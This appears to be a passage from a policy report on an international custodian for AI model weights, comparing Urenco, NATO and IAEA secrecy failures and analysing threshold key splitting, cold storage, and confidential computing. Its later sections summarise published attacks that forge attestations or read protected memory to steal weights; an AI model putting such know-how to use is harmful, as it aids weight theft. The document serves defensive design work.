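The treaty also covers disputes and withdrawals. A government can object on security grounds to another's request for arbitration. A country may withdraw after ten years with a year's notice, but the duties to protect secrets and prevent their use for weapons remain in force until the members agree on how to continue them. A treaty for an AI custodian would need similar provisions, since a departing member's engineers would take their knowledge of the defences home.

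A single member's veto protects the secret well, but it would be less suitable for a custodian that had to release weights in an emergency, because one hostile or nervous member could block the release.

### A. Q. Khan and the subcontractor

The Almelo treaty's security rules were already in force when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in Amsterdam in 1972. His employer was an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities had cleared him for less sensitive work, but in late 1974 he spent about 16 days at the Almelo plant, where he translated secret documents on an advanced German centrifuge design.

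A colleague became suspicious after seeing centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors. In 1975 Pakistani buyers also began asking European companies for specialized parts. The firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work that October, but he was not fired or arrested. In December he left for Pakistan and did not come back.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, claimed 30 years later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. If that is true, the failure went beyond vetting, because the host state had identified a probable thief and let him go, partly at an ally's request. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

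Pakistan used the stolen designs to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the secret of Urenco's three governments spread to countries that had no part in the original theft. Pakistan needed years, factories and a worldwide search for parts to use the designs, whereas a thief with AI weights would need only chips.

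A subcontractor's employee could reach the secret because the people running the project did not enforce the limits on his clearance. A custodian would face the same risk from companies that repaired its chips, tested its models or translated its manuals, and requiring unanimous votes among governments would not protect against it.

### Supplying the machine without the design

Urenco's governments later arranged for more countries to use their centrifuges. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a joint venture between Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva, took over developing and manufacturing the machines. France joined the three original governments in overseeing the technology under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff.

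ETC supplies centrifuges to enrichment plants on what the industry calls a black-box basis. The operator runs the machines, but ETC withholds the information needed to build them, and its own specialists handle the sensitive parts of installation. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the sealed devices that RAND suggests developing.

Even allies accept strict rules under these arrangements. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) governs possible new plants in the United States that would use ETC's centrifuges. Anyone who wants to see classified information needs a clearance from their own country and approval from either the US nuclear regulator or the Quadripartite Agency, which acts for Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands on centrifuge secrets. The second approval lets someone other than the person's own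 government refuse access.

The United States may transfer the technology only to the countries it came from. It needs the Quadripartite Agency's consent to lower the protection of information it has received. If either side loses classified information or reasonably suspects a leak, it must tell the other without delay, whereas the UN had no comparable duty in 2019.

No publicly known theft from Urenco since the 1970s has been as serious as Khan's. This may be because the later controls worked, or because Pakistan's network had already spread the older designs, so other countries had less reason to steal new ones.

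### Failures that came to light

| | IAEA | NATO | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who vets staff** | The agency itself, though states can refuse inspectors | Each member, for its own citizens | National authorities, sometimes with a second approval |
| **Who inspects security** | Internal and external auditors | National authorities and NATO's security office | National agencies, which coordinate through a joint agency |
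| **Who shares the secret** | The inspected state and authorized IAEA staff | 26 states at the time of Simm's arrest, 32 now | Three states at first, four since France joined |
| **How the best-known failure emerged** | The hackers published the data in 2012 | Estonian counter-intelligence caught Simm after 13 years | A colleague and suspicious purchases pointed to Khan |

Undetected thefts can't be counted, so a success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. A body with poor monitoring might have the cleanest record. NATO may look worse than the IAEA partly because its members have counter-intelligence services that look for spies and courts that can try them in public.

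Luck also affects which cases become known. Rainer Rupp, a West German official at NATO headquarters, passed secrets to East Germany for over a decade. The authorities identified him only after East Germany had collapsed and the West had obtained its intelligence files. Like the Iranian archive, those files revealed a theft that the victim had missed. Other unopened files may record thefts that are still unknown.

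The failures show some weak points in these systems. Simm worked in a national ministry and Khan for a subcontractor, so neither needed a job at the shared headquarters. The IAEA server was old equipment. A custodian might secure its own site very well and still lose the weights through a ministry, a supplier or a machine that someone forgot to wipe.

### What clearance depends on

NATO and Urenco have stronger security than most international organizations, largely because their member governments provide background checks, intelligence about foreign spies and the threat of prison. The UN system's shared computing centre can sell its clients monitoring and advice, but it cannot arrest anyone or check police records.

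An international organization could hire private investigators to vet applicants, which might be enough for some jobs. But private investigators could not have found an intelligence service's secret source on Simm, if there was one, or checked an applicant's name against classified lists of suspected agents. The Estonian Security Police warn that a background check only reduces the risk, because someone who passes it honestly may start spying later.

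Relying on members' security clearances works best when members accept one another's vetting decisions, which they do more readily when they face the same adversary. Even then, vetting can fail. Estonia had strong reason to keep Russian agents out of its defence ministry, but it still appointed one. A member that wanted the secret for itself could deliberately clear its own spy.

Even among friendly states, each additional member raises the risk of infiltration. Suppose, for illustration, that each member's clearance authority has a 2% chance of employing a senior spy at any given time, independently of the others. With three members, the chance that at least one authority is compromised is about 6%. With 32 members it is 48%, and with the OPCW's 193 it is 98%. One compromised authority would not expose every secret, because staff should see only what they need. But an adversary can choose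 which authority to infiltrate, so security depends more on the weakest member than on the average one.

The IAEA protects secrets despite having far more members than NATO or Urenco, partly because a state may keep its most sensitive documents at home. Its example therefore does not show that a body with broad membership can easily maintain strict secrecy. A custodian of AI weights could similarly leave the weights in the developer's country and inspect them there, but the developer's government could then still cut off access, as the US government did in June 2026.

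### How far rival members could copy this

If the United States and China both joined a custodian, each would have to accept engineers cleared by the other or insist on vetting them itself. Neither would want to tell the other what its intelligence services knew about an applicant, because that could reveal their sources. The simplest compromise would be to extend the double approval in the American centrifuge agreement so that any major member could reject a candidate without giving reasons. IAEA member states already have a similar right to refuse inspectors.

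Such vetoes would keep out anyone a member already suspected. They would also slow recruitment, and members could use them as leverage in unrelated disputes. A candidate acceptable to both Washington and Beijing might come from a third country with a weaker security service, so an intelligence agency would try to place its agent among that country's candidates.

Rivalry between states could make it harder to copy the weights secretly. SL5 requires two people in the secure area at all times, and if they came from rival states, a spy would need help from someone whose government wanted to catch him. Simm's colleagues had much less reason to watch him, since he was the official in charge of security. However, either member of the pair might be using a false nationality, as Simm's handler did, and the arrangement would do little to stop both from reporting the building's layout and defences to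 their own governments.

Punishing theft would remain difficult. If an engineer stole the weights and fled home, a government that had ordered the theft would be very unlikely to extradite or prosecute him. Members could agree in advance to lose their voting rights or access to the model if their nationals were caught stealing the weights. They would still have to agree on who was responsible, and the UN and the ICRC never publicly identified the hackers who broke into their networks.

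A small group of allied states could copy far more of the NATO and Urenco arrangements. Many of these states already recognize each other's security clearances, and their courts can punish leaks. Urenco needed only three governments, and the group that Abecassis and colleagues propose for mid-sized economies could start at a similar size. But most of the world would have no vote in such a group and little assurance that it would serve them in a crisis. Some members would probably also depend on American intelligence to vet their staff, which is awkward if the group is meant to reduce their dependence on the United States.

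## Storage designs that reduce what the custodian must defend

Besides using background checks to reduce the risk of theft by staff, a custodian could hold less that is worth stealing. It might run the model itself, keep an encrypted copy in a vault, hold one piece of the key to a file stored elsewhere, or hold only the legal authority to order a release. The less it holds, the less a thief can take, but the more its members depend on others when they need the model.

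### From a running model to a signature

| What the custodian holds | What a thief gains | What the custodian can still guarantee | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights online | A working model | Service without the developer, while its chips last | Its members, the host state and eventually chip suppliers |
| Encrypted weights offline | A file that is unreadable without the key | That a copy exists outside the developer's control | The key holders and the host state |
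| One share of the key | One share, useless by itself | That it will contribute its share when the conditions are met | Enough of the other key holders, or whoever has the file |
| Authority to order a release | Internal papers, and perhaps the means to forge an order | That it will give the order | The state that has the file |

Only a live service would have been much use in June 2026, when the American controls lasted 18 days. A custodian with an encrypted copy would have had to hold a vote, gather the key holders, find enough suitable chips and get the model running on them, which could easily have taken longer than the controls lasted. Cold storage is better suited to slower disasters, such as a developer's bankruptcy or a cut-off that lasts for years.

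Cold storage is much easier to defend than online storage. The ICRC's encryption failed because its servers had to decrypt records for anyone with a valid log-in. A drive in a vault doesn't decrypt anything, and it has no web server to patch or staff accounts to steal. The custodian would still have to worry about burglars, dishonest employees and the host state, but even an organization that takes four months to patch a server may be able to secure a vault.

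If someone steals an encrypted copy of the weights, the custodian cannot re-encrypt that copy with a new key. The thief can keep it for years and wait for the original key to leak, so the custodian must protect that key for as long as the model would be worth having.

### Splitting the key

Threshold key sharing divides a key among several holders so that a fixed number of them can rebuild it and fewer cannot. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. With five holders, any three of whom can open the file, it works like this:

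1. The developer encrypts the weights with a long random key, which a computer treats as a number.
2. A program draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. It uses a parabola because three points are enough to fix one and two are not.
3. The program picks five other points on the curve and gives one to each holder. These points are the shares.
4. The developer destroys the key and the curve.
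5. To open the file, any three holders enter their points into a program, which redraws the parabola and reads off where it crosses the axis.

Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = x² + 2x + 7. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the holders receive 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one parabola passes through the points of holders 1, 3 and 5, and it crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. Holders 1 and 3 alone could draw a parabola through their two points for any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic in which values wrap around like hours on a clock, so two shares do not rule out any possible key.

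The whole key still exists in one place when the developer creates it and again when the holders rebuild it. An attacker who had compromised the computer used at either moment could copy the key, so both computers need as much protection as the weights. Holders can replace their shares from time to time by drawing a new curve through the same key. An attacker then can't combine shares stolen before the replacement with shares stolen after it.

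### The odds with five holders

Suppose that each holder has a 0.2 chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others. The key falls if three or more are compromised:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The total is about 0.058, compared with 0.2 if one holder had the whole key. Sharing also makes a release more reliable. If each holder has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable or refusing, a release fails only when at least three are unavailable or refuse, which has a probability of about 0.009.

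Independence is the weak assumption here. All five holders might keep their shares on devices from the same manufacturer. If there is a 0.1 chance that one flaw in those devices opens all five, the risk becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058, or about 0.15. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such holders fail, but they show how the choice of threshold matters:

| Holders needed | Key falls, if holders are independent | Key falls, with the shared flaw | Release fails |
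|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

With the shared flaw, raising the threshold from three to five lowers the risk of theft only from 0.15 to 0.10 and makes a failed release about 48 times as likely. Buying the devices from different suppliers would help more. Holders can also refuse for a shared reason. If there is a 0.1 chance that American pressure makes three of them refuse at once, the chance of a failed release rises from 0.009 to about 0.11.

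A thief who has the key also needs the encrypted file, so the risk of the weights being stolen from cold storage is lower than these figures. But a holder can be compromised without being hacked. If the holders are governments, any three with access to the file could agree to decrypt it in secret.

### Spreading the weights among founding states

Forethought proposes something similar for its American-led project. Each founding state would receive part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The plan names nine likely founders, so six would have to agree: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. With one share each and the same illustrative inputs as before, attackers would have about a 0.003 probability of obtaining the key, and a release would have about a 0.008 probability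 of failing. Both figures are lower than for three of five.

The nine are far from independent, however. The first five on the list belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance and may well buy similar security equipment. The eight besides the United States all depend on it for some of their defence. The shares would also not match the treaty's voting rules, because six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though its 52% of the votes would let it veto a release.

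If each founder held a different ninth of the file, any of them could block a release by losing its part. A program can add enough redundancy that any six of the nine parts can rebuild the file. Each part of a 1-terabyte model would then take up about 167 gigabytes, and all nine would take up 1.5 terabytes. A thief with the key and one part might get up to a sixth of the model, which is more than the tenth that RAND advises defenders to treat as useful to a thief.

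The larger objection is that the split protects the weights only while nobody is using them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the project would have to decrypt the model to train or run it there. If the United States wanted to take over, it could copy the weights then. Forethought's answer is to give the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches in the data centres. But a kill switch would not erase a copy already taken out of the data centre, and it would give saboteurs another target. If each of nine founders could use the switches alone, and each had an independent 0.2 chance of being compromised, an intruder would have a 0.87 chance of being able to shut down the project.

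Forethought calls the plan work in progress and includes the split only "if technically feasible". The split is feasible now for a finished model in cold storage, but nobody has shown how it would keep the weights from the country hosting the chips when the project trains or runs the model every day.

### Leaving the file with a member state

A custodian that had authority only to order a release could leave the weights file in a member state's facility, much as the IAEA leaves some sensitive design documents with the states it inspects. A defence ministry may already have guarded buildings, cleared staff and the support of a counter-intelligence service. The custodian would set the rules, send inspectors and accredit the site, as NATO's authorities do with computer networks.

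A hacker who broke into the custodian would find no weights there. He might find inspection reports that describe the facility's defences, or the digital key the custodian uses to sign its orders. The facility should therefore confirm every order through a separate channel and wait a few days before acting on it.

This arrangement gives a great deal of power to the state that holds the file, which could ignore the order or copy the weights. If the file were in the developer's own country, members would be no better off than they were in June 2026. Members could instead place identical encrypted copies in several countries and give the key shares to other countries. A release would need only one copy, and a state with a copy but no key share could not read it.

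*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in only a few places, because monitoring how a model is used requires watching every place that runs it. Another party would have to be able to verify that those places are secure, including against insiders, and the paper warns that defences against the most capable states could take many years to develop. Encrypted copies that nobody can run would matter less for monitoring, but each would still need to be protected.

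Inspectors would also want to know whether the state was secretly running the model. A method Belfield describes for detecting secret training runs might help. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. This works only for chips the auditor knows about, and a state that had copied the weights would presumably run them on others.

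### Once the model is running

Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model for even a single question, so splitting the key no longer protects the weights once the holders have rebuilt it. From then on, the whole data centre must meet the required level of security, whether the custodian or a member state runs it. For SL5, that means the shielded buildings, isolated network and closely vetted staff that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

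Members that choose cold storage therefore still have to decide where the model would run after a release. If they have not built a secure data centre by then, they will have to wait for one or use a less secure site. Building one in advance would remove much of the saving that made cold storage attractive, though they could use the centre for other secret work in the meantime.

Confidential computing, which RAND calls for at SL4 and above, offers some protection for weights in use, because even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read the protected part of the processor. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. The key holders could agree to send the key only to a machine whose attestation showed the approved software. A dishonest administrator could then operate the machine but not copy the weights.

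Confidential computing doesn't have to slow the model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering users and 10–13% when training, while poorly configured ones lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and did not test whether the protection would stop an attacker.

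*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that confidential computing would stop every attempt to steal the weights. The first is that confidential computing controls who may read the memory on an AI chip but does not encrypt its contents. The weights stay there unencrypted while the service runs, and someone who can physically probe the chip may be able to read them. Asad and Grunseid say the weights remain encrypted in that memory, but the encrypted connections they list run between components and do not include the memory itself. The second reason is that a single unprotected machine breaks the protection for a model spread across many.

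### Where confidential computing has failed

Researchers have broken the protection in the main processor several times. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory to capture the traffic. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys for signing attestations. With the signing keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's confidential computing by running an AI model without protection while the attestation shows that it is protected. Key holders who relied on the attestation would send the key to a machine that the attacker could read.

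In September 2026 another group disclosed DDRop, an attack that makes the processor read old encrypted data as if it were current, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device used in the attack costs less than $200 and that no simple software patch is possible. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access.

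Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside the threats their products are meant to resist, because it requires physical access. That exclusion may be acceptable to a company renting computers from a reputable cloud provider, but it is much less reassuring for a custodian, whose own technicians and host state can reach the machines and are among the most likely thieves.

Guarding the building more closely would not be enough either, because some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one in which whoever controls the host machine can change how data moves inside an AMD processor while it starts up, then read the protected memory and forge attestations. AMD released updates, but in September 2026 XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same part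 of the processor. A custodian should probably use confidential computing because it makes theft harder, but count it as one layer among several.

A more ambitious design is the sealed device that RAND suggested in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls it a secure weight module and sets out what it would take to build one. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request for an answer. If someone tried to open it, it would erase its secrets.

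Such a module might suit a custodian well, because rival members could share a machine that none of them could open. Gekker and colleagues mention international verification as one possible use. But they think a complete module is probably several years from production, and leading firms estimate that tamper resistance alone could take 18 months to four years. Someone would also have to make the device and control its keys. In confidential computing today, the chip vendor usually does both, and an American vendor would leave the custodian exposed to the US government again.

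### Checking that the deposit is real and still there

A developer might deposit the wrong file, such as an older model or a deliberately weakened one, and nobody could tell once it was encrypted. An auditor would need to test the model before encryption. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the British government's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model without seeing its weights. Anthropic placed the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of the kind used in confidential computing, and the institute added a set of biology questions that Anthropic never saw. The evaluation ran in under two hours. The method would need further work for the largest models.

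A custodian's auditor could ask the deposited model and the developer's commercial service the same questions and compare the answers. The model should be encrypted in the same session and given a fingerprint, a short number that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise the developer could pass the test with one file and deposit another. The deposit also has to include the software that runs the model, because the weights are of little use without it.

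Later checks can be automatic. One proposal, originally meant for developers that promise to keep their retired models, would have the holder regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. In a typical version, a public source of random numbers selects some blocks of the file, and the holder calculates an answer that only someone with those blocks could give. Anyone can check the answer against the fingerprint, and the answer reveals nothing about the file's contents. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 300 random blocks would have about a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Both the proofs and the storage cost little. Keeping several terabytes in a commercial cloud costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year.

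A developer could use such proofs to show that it still had a model without depositing a copy anywhere. This would carry less risk of theft than using a custodian, because it creates no new target. It would not have helped foreign users in June 2026, though, when everyone knew that Anthropic still had the weights.

The proofs also don't show that the file is a real model, which is why the auditor has to come first. Nor do they rule out other copies or show that the key shares still work. Some forms of threshold sharing let the holders jointly decrypt a harmless test message without rebuilding the key, and a custodian could require this once or twice a year. Without these tests, members might discover during a crisis that three of the five holders had lost their shares.

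### Deposits go out of date

A deposited model soon falls behind the developer's newer ones. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a model stored in a vault for a year might be no better than one anybody could download.

To stay useful, the custodian would need a new deposit every few months, each with its own audit, key and set of shares. Each transfer would also give thieves another chance to steal the file, because it has to leave the developer's building. A developer short of time might skip deposits, and a court would struggle to force a foreign company to hand over its best model.

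The developer's government could also intervene before a deposit. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a White House order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview that would give the US government access to the most capable American models before any other trusted partner. The US government would therefore usually know about a model before the custodian did, and could use its export rules to keep the model in the United States. Members would still have the previous deposit, but it would lose value with every release.

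A deposited model that is no longer worth running commercially may still help someone write malware. The custodian could guard it indefinitely or make it unreadable by destroying the key. In the three-of-five scheme, three holders would have to destroy their shares, since the remaining two could not rebuild the key. Members would have to trust that those three had not kept copies, because nobody can prove they have deleted something.
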